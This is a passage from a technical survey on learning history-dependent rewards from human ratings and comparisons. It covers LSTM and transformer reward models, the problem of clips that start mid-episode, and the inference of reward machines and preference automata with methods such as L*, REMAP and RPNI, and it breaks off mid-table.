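The fitted network then supplied both the reward and the memory to a learning agent. The memory vector reset at the start of each episode, and the LSTM updated it at every step. The agent received the updated vector along with the ordinary state, so Early and colleagues could use standard reinforcement-learning algorithms without modification. They scored the trained agents on the true reward and compared them with two other groups, both trained on the true reward. One group had access to the true memory, such as whether the agent had the key, while the other observed only the ordinary state.

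Agents without the memory did poorly even with the true reward. Of the learned rewards, the one from the network with the skip connection produced the best agents. Their performance came closest to that of agents with both the true reward and the memory, and exceeded it on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, at their peak they earned around 200 points from hovering, while agents trained with the other two LSTMs almost never hovered.

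Surprisingly, agents trained on a learned copy of the reward performed better than agents trained on the original. Early and colleagues suggest that the copy was easier to learn from. In Lunar Lander, the true reward is the same throughout the hover zone, but the learned reward was higher in the upper half, where the craft is less likely to drop out of the zone. The learned reward also rose gradually from the pad to the zone.

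Another, simpler reason may be the scale of the agents' inputs. On these two tasks the true memory is a step count, which reaches 100 in Timer and 50 in Lunar Lander, while on the other three it never exceeds 1. If the agents received the raw count alongside coordinates between 0 and 1, the difference in scale could have slowed their learning, whereas an LSTM's memory values always lie between -1 and 1. Repeating the experiment with rescaled counts would show how much of the advantage came from the learned reward.

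### Probing the memory

Early and colleagues also wrote trajectories by hand and tracked how the memory vector changed. On Charger, the vector followed the rising charge. On Key, it jumped when the agent collected the key and again when it entered the treasure zone.

Of the ten trained networks, the one with the lowest step-reward error showed a fault in a probe on the Key task. The agent went straight to the treasure without the key and stayed there, and the network's memory vector slowly drifted into the region that represents "has the key and is at the treasure".

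Early and colleagues suspect that the problem came from how they built the dataset. They filtered it so that half of the trajectories reached the treasure after the key, a quarter never found the key, and a quarter found the key but not the treasure. They set no separate quota for agents that visited the treasure without the key, so very few trajectories showed a long stay there without it. Time spent at the treasure therefore predicted possession of the key. The held-out trajectories came from the same filter, so the average error on them did not reveal the problem. The researchers suggest that adding the missing category might have reduced it.

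### From ratings to comparisons

Early and colleagues say their labels differ from human ones in the form of each label, the number of labels and the noise in them, but they tested only the noise.

When comparisons replace ratings, the networks themselves can stay as they are, and only the loss has to change. The same LSTM reads both trajectories from the same starting memory and predicts the returns $\hat G(A)$ and $\hat G(B)$. These enter the Bradley-Terry formula as before. If the evaluator prefers $A$, the loss is $L=-\log P(A\succ B)$, and differentiating it with respect to a single step reward gives

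$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t}=\begin{cases}-(1-P(A\succ B)) & \text{for each step of }A,\\ \;\;\,1-P(A\succ B) & \text{for each step of }B.\end{cases}$$

If the network gave the actual answer a probability of 60 per cent, the comparison pushes every step reward in $A$ up with a strength of 0.4 and every step reward in $B$ down with the same strength. One answer therefore cannot show which step mattered. The network can identify the treasure as the cause only after many comparisons in which the other steps appear on both the winning and losing sides.

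The same signal also trains the memory. Changing the memory at the key would change the reward at the treasure many steps later, so backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, also adjusts the memory update at the key. The instance-space design is still preferable for comparisons, because they would again correct only the final output of an embedding-space network, and step rewards taken as differences would be no more reliable than before.

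Pass/fail ratings need a similar change. The probability of a pass becomes a logistic function of the predicted return minus a learned threshold.

Kim and colleagues adapted the LSTM in this way when they trained it on human comparisons of simulated robots. In the mazes, the LSTM did slightly better than the Markov network on average, but the difference varied widely between datasets. On one medium-sized maze dataset, agents trained with the LSTM reward scored 62.9 and those trained with the Markov reward scored 31.1. On one large maze dataset, the LSTM's agents scored 0 in all eight runs, while the Markov network's agents averaged 5.9. Kim and colleagues gave the policy only the current state, not the LSTM's memory, so they did not test the full arrangement that Early and colleagues used.

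### Clips that begin in mid-episode

The trajectories of Early and colleagues all start at the beginning of an episode, when the agent never has the key. But evaluators usually compare short clips, and most of these begin later. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, for example, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) generate possible continuations from a random moment in an episode and ask a person to compare them. When the observations are images, an LSTM reads the sequence and a second network predicts the reward from its final output. They assume that the person's reward depends only on the current state and action, and so not on earlier events. If the reward has a memory, the value of that memory at the start of each clip is unknown.

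On the ring of four positions, the reward for the clip "east passage, treasure" depends on where the episode began. If it began at the west passage, the agent collected the key before the clip started and earns 1 at the treasure. If it began at the east passage, the agent has no key and earns nothing. Both clips contain the same positions, so a recurrent network that starts each with an empty memory gives them the same return, as a Markov network would. The loss on a comparison between them therefore cannot fall below $\log 2$.

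An empty starting memory can also distort the reward itself. Suppose that the video shows whether the agent is holding the key, though the recorded state does not. Evaluators compare a clip that ends at the treasure with one in which nothing happens. They choose the treasure 90 per cent of the time if the agent has the key, and 50 per cent if not. The treasure should then earn $\log 9$, about 2.2, with the key and 0 without it. Now suppose that in 80 per cent of the treasure clips the agent had collected the key before the clip began. Over all these clips, evaluators choose the treasure at a rate of

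$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.5=0.82.$$

A network that starts each clip in the "no key" state fits this rate by giving the treasure a reward of $\log(0.82/0.18)$, about 1.5, without the key. Even if the network learns the correct reward of 2.2 with the key from other clips, an agent may skip the key. With ten steps left and four needed to fetch the key, the agent can earn $6\times 2.2=13.2$ by fetching it or $10\times 1.5=15$ by going straight to the treasure.

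This error is hard to detect from the training loss, which is about 0.47 per comparison, while a model that accounted for the key would reach 0.40. The error also grows as the policy improves, because more of the new clips begin with the agent already holding the key.

*Comparing whole episodes* removes the problem, since every episode starts with the same memory, but evaluators have to watch longer videos and each answer is spread over more steps. Matching the starting points of the two clips does not remove the problem. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, which makes the comparison fairer. But if both clips begin mid-episode with the key in hand, an empty memory is wrong for both, and a preference for the clip that reaches the treasure would still teach the network that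 the treasure is valuable without the key.

*A warm-up prefix* uses the part of the episode that came before the clip. If the clip starts at step $m$ and lasts $n$ steps, the network reads the episode from the beginning but adds up only the rewards inside the clip:

$$\hat G(\text{clip})=\sum_{t=m}^{m+n-1}\hat R(s_t,a_t,\hat h_{t+1}).$$

On the ring, the prefix "west passage, key" sets the memory to 1 before the clip begins, and the network can learn rewards of 2.2 and 0. Training should backpropagate through the prefix, because the network has to learn to record the key pick-up, which happens there. A shortened prefix works only if it still includes the pick-up.

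The evaluator also needs to know the relevant history. If the video does not show whether the agent has the key, people's answers cannot depend on it, and the fitted reward will treat the key as irrelevant. To prevent this, evaluators need to see the earlier footage or an on-screen note saying whether the agent has the key.

*A learned starting state* is useful when the steps before a clip are missing. The network learns one memory vector for clips with an unknown past and uses the normal starting value for clips that start at the beginning of an episode. Because all clips with an unknown past share the same vector, the network cannot distinguish those where the agent already had the key, so its predictions for them do not improve. But it no longer has to treat an unknown past as "no key". In the example, the treasure might earn about 1.5 from the "unknown" state, while the network learns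 from clips at the start of an episode that the treasure earns 0 without the key. A new agent's episodes always start from the normal value, so the inflated reward need not affect it. This only works if the data include enough clips from the start of an episode.

If the full episodes were saved, the prefix is the best first choice. Using it takes more computation, but evaluators don't have to answer more questions as long as the video shows the relevant facts.

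### Later sequence models

Several later models replace the recurrent memory with attention, as the transformer of Kim and colleagues does. *PrefMMT* (2024) also produces non-Markovian step rewards and sums them in the Bradley-Terry formula. Both models score a new agent from a sliding window of its most recent steps, so their rewards depend on the past only as far back as the window reaches. In the key example, once the pick-up falls outside the window, the model cannot distinguish an agent with the key from one without it.

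*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that arrive periodically, for instance when a person assesses the agent's recent behaviour. It models each such reward as a weighted sum of non-Markovian terms, one per step. The terms themselves capture the dependence on other steps. Attention sets the weights, giving more to critical moments because evaluators do not count every moment equally.

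A transformer does not automatically take account of order. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) spreads a delayed reward over the steps that led to it, but its experiments leave out positional encoding, the part of the input that gives each step's place in the sequence. The network therefore treats an episode as an unordered collection, and the reward it gives a step depends on which other steps occurred but not on their order. On the ring, it would be unable to distinguish key-then-treasure from treasure-then-key. The paper recommends including the encoding for non-Markovian rewards. It also recommends treating each stretch between rewards as a new episode when rewards arrive several times in an episode. With a history-dependent reward, this would bring back the problem of unknown starting memory at every boundary.

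The largest of these models is Robometer, a general reward model for robots. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with four billion parameters on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, with some human videos. Robometer takes an instruction and a video, and its step reward is its estimate, after each frame, of how much of the task is complete on a scale from 0 to 1.

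Robometer also learns from comparisons, using a separate output that predicts which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better. Unlike the Bradley-Terry models above, it makes this prediction without adding up rewards. The comparisons affect the progress estimates only because both outputs share a network. Liang and colleagues built the pairs automatically, so they needed no new human judgments. They paired successful attempts with failed ones, videos of the right task with videos of another, and normal videos with partly reversed copies.

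The comparisons still improved the reward considerably. The researchers measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in robot videos collected separately from the training data. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect order, was 0.31 with progress estimates alone, 0.54 with comparisons and 0.64 once the training data also included failed attempts.

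Robometer's reward can depend on the past, since each progress estimate uses the current frame and earlier ones. But the model reads only eight frames at a time, always including the first and the current one. After 100 frames, the frames it reads are about 14 apart, so a brief event such as picking up a key could fall between them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the model's memory for specific events in very long or partially observed tasks.

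The training targets also do little to make the network use its memory. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$. In a reversed video, the targets fall again as the frames run backwards. In many tasks, a network could predict these values well from the current frame alone. Failed attempts without progress labels enter training only through the comparisons, so an attempt in which the robot reached the treasure without the key would not directly correct the progress estimate.

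On a real robot arm, training with Robometer's reward raised the success rate from 20 to 85 per cent on a one-stage task and from 20 to 70 per cent on a two-stage task. For the two-stage task, another vision-language model split the instruction into stages, and the system moved to the second stage when Robometer predicted that the first was complete. A stage number with two possible values, stored outside the reward model, therefore recorded whether the first stage was finished.

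## Inferring a reward machine by asking for comparisons

A recurrent network has to learn what to remember, and its memory can drift, as it did in one network on the Key task. A finite-state machine's memory cannot drift, because at each step an explicit rule determines its next state. People can also read and check the finished machine's rules. But someone has to choose the events beforehand. An algorithm can then recover the whole machine from comparisons if the evaluator's answers meet some demanding conditions.

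### States, events and outputs

A labelling function examines each step of a trajectory and returns a label, which is the set of events that occurred in that step. Xu and colleagues define a reward machine by a finite set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$ and two functions:

$$\delta:U\times 2^{\mathcal P}\to U,\qquad \sigma:U\times 2^{\mathcal P}\to\mathbb R.$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of events, and $2^{\mathcal P}$ is the set of possible labels, which are the subsets of $\mathcal P$. A machine in state $u$ that reads the label $\ell$ outputs the reward $\sigma(u,\ell)$ and moves to the state $\delta(u,\ell)$. The state $u$ is therefore a memory state with finitely many values, and $\delta$ is its update rule. Xu and colleagues use four states for the self-driving car that must obey the right-of-way rules: on a priority road, on an ordinary road, stopped at an intersection on an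 ordinary road, and in breach of the rules.

In the key example, the events *k* and *t* never occur in the same step, so there are only three labels. Let *p*, for passage, stand for a step with neither event.

Because $\sigma$ attaches rewards to transitions, a reward machine is a type of Mealy machine. A Moore machine attaches outputs to states instead, so the reward depends only on the state that the machine has just entered. The key example needs three states in this form:

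| State | Output | After *k* | After *t* | After *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key (start) | 0 | Has key | No key | No key |
| Has key | 0 | Has key | At treasure with key | Has key |
| At treasure with key | 1 | Has key | At treasure with key | Has key |

On the ring of four positions, trajectory A produces the labels *p, k, p, t* and ends in the state that gives a reward of 1. Trajectory B produces *p, t, p, k* and never reaches that state.

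"Has key" and "at treasure with key" have the same transitions and differ only in output. A Mealy machine can merge them and put the reward of 1 on the *t* transition, which leaves two states. Converting a Mealy machine into a Moore machine means splitting any state whose incoming transitions give different rewards. The two forms can represent the same rewards, so an algorithm that learns one can also be used to obtain the other.

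Many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses reward machines with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure that the agent cannot undo.

### Angluin's L*

L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a finite automaton that sorts sequences into two classes. The algorithm is the learner, and whoever answers its queries is the teacher. In a membership query, the learner submits one sequence and the teacher gives its class. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete automaton. The teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton misclassifies.

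For a reward machine, the class of a sequence is the reward for its last step. Two histories can share a state if no continuation leads to different rewards. For example, *k* and *kp* can share a state because the agent has the key after both. The empty sequence $\varepsilon$ and *k* both have a value of 0, but they need different states because *t* earns a reward after *k* and none after $\varepsilon$.

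L* looks for such differences with an observation table. The rows are prefixes (the histories tried so far) and all their one-event extensions. The columns are suffixes (continuations), and each cell holds the value of the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state until a new column separates them.

The learner can build an automaton from the table once two conditions hold:

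- The table is *closed* if the row of every one-event extension matches the row of some prefix. Otherwise, a transition would lead to a state that does not exist yet, so the learner adds the extension to the prefixes.
- The table is *consistent* if prefixes with identical rows still have identical rows after any further event. Otherwise, one state would need two destinations for the same event, so the learner adds a column that separates the prefixes.

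Each distinct prefix row then becomes a state. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the table and continues.

### REMAP on the key machine

L* needs the value of every cell in its table, but a comparison gives only the order of two values. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, solve this with an algorithm called REMAP. It fills the table with variables, uses comparisons to find which variables are equal and how the others are ordered, and assigns numbers to them later. It needs the list of events and the list of possible outputs (here 0 and 1) in advance.

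At the start, the empty sequence $\varepsilon$ is the only prefix and the only suffix, so the table contains $\varepsilon$ and its extensions *k*, *t* and *p*. REMAP gives each sequence a variable. None of the four sequences ends with a reward, so the teacher calls them all equal. REMAP then replaces the four variables with a single one, $x$, in a step called unification.

All the rows are now identical, so the table is closed and consistent. It describes a machine with one state and the output $x$. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, chooses a number for $x$. Both 0 and 1 are allowed, so suppose it chooses 0. The resulting machine always outputs 0, and the teacher rejects it with the counterexample *kt*, whose true value is 1.

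REMAP adds *k* and *kt* to the prefixes, which adds six sequences to the table. The teacher judges *kt* and *ktt* equal and prefers both to the other eight sequences. Unification leaves two variables, $x$ and $y$, with $x<y$. The counterexample fixes $y$ at 1, so $x$ must be 0.

The table is closed but no longer consistent. The rows for $\varepsilon$ and *k* both contain $x$, yet adding *t* gives $x$ in one case and $y$ in the other. REMAP adds *t* as a column and requests comparisons for the seven sequences that this creates:

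| Prefix or extension | With nothing added | Followed by *t* | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $x$ | $x$ | No key |
| *k* | $x$ | $y$ | Has key |
| *kt* | $y$ | $y$ | At treasure with key |
| *t*, *p* | $x$ | $x$ | No key |
| *kk*, *kp*, *ktk*, *ktp* | $x$ | $y$ | Has key |
| *ktt* | $y$ | $y$ | At treasure with key |

The table now has three distinct prefix rows, and every extension matches one of them. REMAP reads the transitions from the table and gets the correct machine, which the teacher accepts at the second equivalence query. If the solver had first chosen 1 for $x$, the teacher might have returned $\varepsilon$ with the value 0, and REMAP would then have needed a third query.

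The finished table covers 17 different sequences, which form 136 pairs. REMAP sorts the sequences to avoid comparing every pair. It sorts new sequences with randomised quicksort, which compares each item with a randomly chosen one and then sorts the resulting groups. It then merges the new sequences into the list it has already sorted. With only two outputs, it would be simpler to compare each of the other 16 sequences with $\varepsilon$, and this would be enough to show which earn 0 and which earn 1.

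### Guarantees and cost

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct machine if the teacher always answers correctly. Every counterexample must either reveal the value of another variable or lead to a machine with more states. For a machine with $n$ states and $|\Sigma^O|$ possible outputs, this limits the number of equivalence queries to

$$n+|\Sigma^O|-1.$$

The key machine has three states and two outputs, so the limit is four queries.

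The number of comparisons depends on how many sequences enter the table. Let $|\Sigma^I|$ be the number of labels and $m$ the length of the longest counterexample. The table then contains at most

$$N=\big(n+m(n+|\Sigma^O|-1)\big)\big(1+|\Sigma^I|\big)\,n$$

sequences. The first factor bounds the prefixes, since each counterexample adds at most $m$ of them. The second adds their one-event extensions, and the third counts the suffixes. For fixed lists of labels and outputs, sorting takes $O(mn^2\ln(mn^2))$ comparisons, which means that the number grows no faster than this expression apart from a constant factor.

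Suppose the episode ends when the agent reaches the treasure with the key. Hsiung and colleagues handle such tasks by adding a HALT state, which the machine enters after the end and never leaves. The key machine then has four states. With three labels, two outputs and counterexamples of length 5, the limit is

$$(4+5\times5)\times4\times4=464$$

sequences. Quicksort needs about 4,400 comparisons on average to sort 464 items without ties. In this task most of the sequences tie, which makes sorting much cheaper. In experiments with exact equivalence queries, Hsiung and colleagues found that REMAP used about $0.2114\,N\ln N$ comparisons. At $N=464$ this comes to about 600, against the 464 direct ratings that L* would need for the same table.

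About 600 comparisons is within the range of 100 to 1,000 answers per dataset that Kim and colleagues gave for their simulated robots. The limit is also higher than a small machine with short counterexamples needs, as the 17 sequences in the example show. However, it grows quickly with the number of labels. OfficeWorld, a grid of rooms often used to test reward machines, has eight events in the version that Parac and colleagues use. If all 256 combinations counted as labels, the limit for a four-state machine would be 29,812 sequences. Allowing at most one event per step reduces it to 1,160, so excluding impossible combinations from the start is worthwhile.

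### Tests with simulated teachers

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four tasks in OfficeWorld and ten in CraftWorld, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The OfficeWorld tasks include delivering coffee and mail and patrolling between rooms. In CraftWorld, the agent gathers materials and makes tools in a given order while avoiding hazards. For every task, the teacher was a program with access to the true reward machine.

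With exact equivalence queries, REMAP always recovered the correct machine, as the proof guarantees. Hsiung and colleagues also replaced the exact check with a sample. The teacher draws random event sequences and compares the machine's output on each with the true value. If it finds no disagreement, it accepts the machine. For the $k$th equivalence query, a sample of

$$m_k\ge\frac1\epsilon\left(\ln\frac1d+k\ln2\right)$$

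sequences is enough to ensure that, with probability at least $1-d$, the final machine is wrong on no more than a share $\epsilon$ of sequences drawn in the same way.

They ran this version 100 times per task and varied the sample size. As the samples grew, the share of runs that recovered the exact machine approached 1 on all 14 tasks. The regret of the resulting policies approached 0. Regret is how much less reward per step an agent earned by training on the learned machine instead of the true one.

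"Exact" in these runs means that the two machines agreed on every sequence in a large test set. The sets had about 35,000 sequences for the smaller tasks and between 1.4 and 24.6 million for six of the CraftWorld tasks. They combined random sequences with sequences that followed the true machine's specified transitions, so the tests were unlikely to miss an important difference.

The experiments also revealed an ambiguity in the published reward machines for those six CraftWorld tasks. When two events occurred in the same step, the machines allowed two different transitions, so Hsiung and colleagues had to add a state for that case. A person writing a reward machine by hand can easily overlook this kind of ambiguity.

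### Replacing the program with a person

These results show that the search works when the answers are perfect, but not that a person could give such answers. A person would have four difficulties.

**Consistent answers.** *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes human input to reward learning as routinely suboptimal. A single wrong answer can damage a REMAP table. Suppose that, in the last round of the key example, the teacher mistakenly prefers *pt* to $\varepsilon$. REMAP assigns $y$ to *pt*, which makes the rows for *p* and *k* identical, so the resulting machine treats walking through a passage as collecting the key. If the teacher then returns *pt* as a counterexample with the value 0, the constraints require $y$ to be both 0 and 1 and have no solution. REMAP cannot withdraw an answer, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers to future work.

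With an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance of getting all 16 comparisons right is 44 per cent. For an even chance of getting all 600 right, the error rate would have to be below about 0.12 per cent. Taking the majority of five independent answers to each comparison reduces a 5 per cent error rate to this level, but raises the number of answers to 3,000. A majority vote would not correct a mistake that the evaluators share. Bradley-Terry models tolerate occasional errors because they predict probabilities. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) tests such models with a simulated teacher that gives the wrong answer 10 or 15 per cent of the time, and notes that no reward function fits some of the resulting sets of answers. REMAP would usually stop at the first such contradiction.

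**Known events.** This condition depends mainly on the detector that labels the steps. If it misses the key, REMAP records *kt* as *pt*, and a correct answer from the evaluator has the same effect as a mistake. Parac and colleagues argue that real detectors always make some errors, which lead to incorrect machines. Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each machine state. In one example, a detector reports coffee and the method assigns only 65 per cent to "has coffee", because a false alarm is still plausible. When fitting the machine, Prob-IRM attaches a penalty to each example, so it can leave a doubtful one unexplained if explaining it would require a much more complicated machine.

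In simulated tasks with noisy labels, Prob-IRM did about as well as methods with a handwritten machine and better than agents with a recurrent memory. It learns from whether an episode reached the goal or a dead end rather than from comparisons. Penalties of this kind could still soften REMAP's constraints, which would address errors by both the detector and the evaluator.

REMAP also chooses event sequences without checking whether the environment allows them. On the ring, no trajectory can produce *kk*, so an evaluator would have to imagine it. Xu and colleagues note that machines that differ only on impossible sequences give the same rewards in practice. A learner could therefore skip such queries without harm.

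**Counterexamples with true values.** People cannot check a reward machine on every possible sequence, but they can watch an agent trained on it and object when the agent does something wrong, such as waiting at the treasure without the key. The objection provides both a counterexample and its value. A lack of objections is weak evidence that the machine is correct, because the agent may never have reached a situation where the machine is wrong.

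The sampled check is more systematic, but it needs the ratings that comparisons were supposed to replace. With $\epsilon$ and $d$ both at 5 per cent, it takes 74 sequences for the first equivalence query and 130 for the fifth. A four-state machine with two outputs may need all five queries, for a total of up to 510 ratings. L* could fill the whole 464-sequence table with fewer ratings than that, although it would also need equivalence queries. The guarantee covers only sequences drawn in the same way as the sample. In the experiments, these sequences averaged five random events, and a trained agent would produce different ones.

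An evaluator could do part of this checking with comparisons. Hsiung and colleagues define a weaker form of equivalence, in which a machine only has to rank all sequences correctly, and the evaluator could test the ranking on sampled pairs. In the key example, the correct ranking also determines the rewards, because the lower output can only be 0 and the higher one 1.

**Comparing final outputs.** REMAP's simulated teacher compares two sequences by their final outputs, which are the rewards for their last steps, rather than by their returns. On the ring, both methods favour trajectory A. But *kt* and *ktt* both end with a reward of 1, so REMAP's teacher ranks them equal, while an evaluator who adds up rewards would rank $\varepsilon$ below *kt* and *kt* below *ktt*. That ranking has three levels, but only two outputs are permitted, so the solver would fail in the second round.

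If the return can take only a few values, REMAP could learn the return itself as the machine's output. This suits a task that gives a single reward, but not one that can give a reward at every step, because the machine would then need at least one state for every possible return.

People can meet this condition if the question concerns a clear outcome, such as which of two deliveries succeeded, but it is harder to meet in mid-task. Many people shown *k* and *p* would probably prefer *k* because the agent has made progress, although neither sequence has earned any reward. When the outcome is a clear success or failure, however, a comparison is hardly easier than a rating, because calling two attempts equal requires judging both. REMAP is more attractive when outcomes have several grades, such as the classes safe, risky, dangerous and fatal that Hsiung and colleagues suggest for sequences of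 events. People may be able to rank such outcomes reliably without agreeing on where one grade ends and the next begins.

### Combining comparisons with pass/fail ratings

*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2023) relaxes the condition on final outputs. Its method learns an automaton that accepts or rejects whole trajectories. The evaluator answers membership queries by rating a trajectory pass or fail, and preference queries by comparing trajectories, with "equal" and "incomparable" also allowed as answers.

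The method of Shah and colleagues assumes that evaluators never prefer a failed trajectory to a successful one, or call the two equal. Evaluators may still prefer one success to another, such as *kt* to *kppt* because it is faster. Under REMAP, this preference would mean that the two sequences have different rewards. Under the method of Shah and colleagues, it rules out only automata that accept *kppt* and reject *kt*. An answer of "equal" rules out automata that accept one trajectory and reject the other, and an answer of "incomparable" rules out none.

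This assumption is easier for a person to satisfy, but each comparison gives less information. Comparisons alone can never identify the correct automaton, because an automaton that accepts everything and one that rejects everything are both consistent with any set of preferences.

#### Choosing the next query

At each step, a solver finds two automata that fit all the answers so far, along with a few trajectories on which they disagree. From these trajectories, the method picks one candidate for a rating and one pair for a comparison, in each case looking for the query that would rule out the most automata in the worst case. It then scores the two candidates by

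$$\text{loss}=\frac{\text{cost of this query}}{\text{cost of the dearer type}}\times\text{share of automata that remain}.$$

Suppose a rating has a cost of 1 and a comparison has a cost of 0.25. If the rating would leave half of the candidate automata, its loss is 0.5. A comparison that would leave three quarters of them has a loss of $0.25\times0.75$, or about 0.19, so it is the better choice.

The share that remains depends on the evaluator's answer, which is not yet known, so the method estimates it with two rules. One assumes the worst case, ignoring the possibility that the evaluator answers "incomparable". The other uses the average loss from earlier queries of the same type, so the method is less likely to ask for comparisons if the evaluator often cannot choose. Each rule assigns a probability to each query. A bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing among options with uncertain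 outcomes, gradually gives more weight to the rule that has performed better.

#### Results

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on a robot that must dry off on a brown tile after crossing water and before reaching a charging tile. The simulated evaluator labeled about a tenth of the pairs incomparable. As ratings became more burdensome, the method replaced each one it avoided with about two comparisons. A version of L* needed 11 ratings for the same task. The mixed method could use fewer ratings, but it needed more answers in total.

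They also used the Tomita languages, a common benchmark of seven small automata. The table shows the average number of queries over 20 trials when a rating costs 8 and a comparison costs 1. The last two columns show these numbers multiplied by their costs, excluding equivalence queries, which were the same for both methods.

| Tomita language | Ratings, no comparisons | Ratings, mixed | Comparisons, mixed | Total cost, no comparisons | Total cost, mixed |
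|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

The mixed method needed fewer ratings for every language, and for language 5 it cut the total cost by more than half. For languages 4 and 7, it needed so many comparisons that the total cost rose. When ratings and comparisons cost the same, the mixed method was more expensive for all seven languages. Combining the two therefore makes sense only if ratings are much harder to obtain than comparisons, and even then the savings depend on the task.

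Larger automata can require many more comparisons. Language 4 rejects any string with more than two zeros in a row. When Shah and colleagues changed the limit from two to four, the automaton grew from four states to six. At the same 8:1 cost ratio, the number of comparisons rose from 84 to 219 and the number of ratings from 7 to 24.

Unlike REMAP, this method can continue after some mistakes in the evaluator's answers. If no automaton fits all the answers, the solver identifies a set that conflict, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The method can drop these answers or ask the evaluator to correct them. In a test on language 6, it needed more queries as the error rate rose, partly because dropping a conflicting set can also discard correct answers. A mistake that conflicts with no other answer stays in the data. To catch such mistakes, Shah and colleagues suggest asking redundant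 questions about the final automaton.

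## Inferring an automaton from a fixed set of comparisons

REMAP and the method of Shah and colleagues both choose which questions to put to evaluators. But a team may have a fixed set of comparisons and no way to collect more, for instance because the data came from somebody else. If the comparison needed to settle a detail of the automaton is missing, the algorithm has to guess.

*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) presents a method that takes a fixed list of pairs of event sequences, each labelled "better", "equal" or "incomparable", and returns a preference automaton.

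### Ranks instead of rewards

A preference automaton reads events and changes state like a reward machine, but each state has a rank instead of a reward. The ranks are partially ordered, so some pairs may have no order between them. To compare two event sequences, one runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of their final states. If the ranks are the same, the sequences are equally good. If one rank is higher, the sequence with that rank is better, and if the ranks are unordered, the sequences are incomparable.

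Rahmani and Fu's example is a bee-like robot that pollinates the tulips, daisies and orchids in a garden. Its battery is limited, it cannot pollinate in the rain, and it has to wait whenever it meets a bird, so it may not get to every flower. Its supervisor distinguishes four outcomes:

- The best is to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other type.
- One middling outcome is to pollinate two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
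- The other middling outcome is to pollinate only tulips.
- The worst is to pollinate nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids.

The supervisor considers the two middling outcomes incomparable. A numerical return cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. As with REMAP, the evaluator has to judge what a sequence has achieved by the time it ends, rather than add up rewards along the way.

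### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

If the answers to the comparisons are consistent, some automaton fits them. One such automaton has a separate state for every prefix of every sequence in the data, but it predicts nothing about new sequences. A small automaton has to use the same state for different prefixes, which is how it generalises.

Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton with at most $k$ states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete. A proposed automaton is easy to check by running every pair of trajectories through it. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find the smallest automaton that fits in polynomial time for every dataset.

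The proof starts from an older NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether an ordinary automaton with at most $k$ states can correctly classify a given set of accepted and rejected sequences. Rahmani and Fu turn these labels into comparisons by declaring all accepted sequences equal to one another, all rejected sequences equal to one another, and every accepted sequence better than every rejected one. The translation takes little computation, since ten accepted and ten rejected sequences give only 190 pairs.

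An automaton that sorts the sequences becomes a preference automaton if its accepting states get a high rank and its other states a low one. Conversely, any preference automaton that fits the comparisons must give all the accepted sequences one rank and all the rejected sequences a lower one. Making the states with the higher rank accepting solves the original problem with the same number of states. A fast method for learning from comparisons would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

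### Merging states

Rahmani and Fu avoid an exhaustive search by adapting RPNI, a method from 1992 that starts with a large automaton and merges its states.

The algorithm first groups sequences connected by "equal" answers, directly or through a chain, and each group becomes a rank. The "better" answers then order the groups, again directly or through a chain. An "incomparable" answer adds no connection, so the algorithm treats two unconnected groups as incomparable whether an evaluator said so or nobody asked for a comparison.

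It then builds a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the sequences. The state where a compared sequence ends gets the rank of that sequence's group, and the other states have no rank yet.

Finally, the algorithm goes through the states from the shortest sequence to the longest and tries to merge each one with an earlier state. If a merged state has two destinations for the same event, those destinations have to merge as well, and so on. If this would join two states with different ranks, the algorithm rejects the merge and tries the next candidate. Otherwise it keeps the merge and never reconsiders it.

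### Five comparisons from the key example

Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches the treasure with the key. Steps through the passages change nothing before then, so the sequences can leave them out. An evaluator has given five answers ($\varepsilon$ is again the empty sequence):

- $\varepsilon$ and *t* are equal.
- *t* and *k* are equal.
- *k* and *kk* are equal.
- *kt* is better than *t*.
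- *kt* and *kkt* are equal.

The "equal" answers produce a group with $\varepsilon$, *t*, *k* and *kk* and another with *kt* and *kkt*. The answer that *kt* is better than *t* makes the first group low and the second high. The prefix tree has six states, one for each sequence, and the algorithm tries these merges:

| Merge | What follows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
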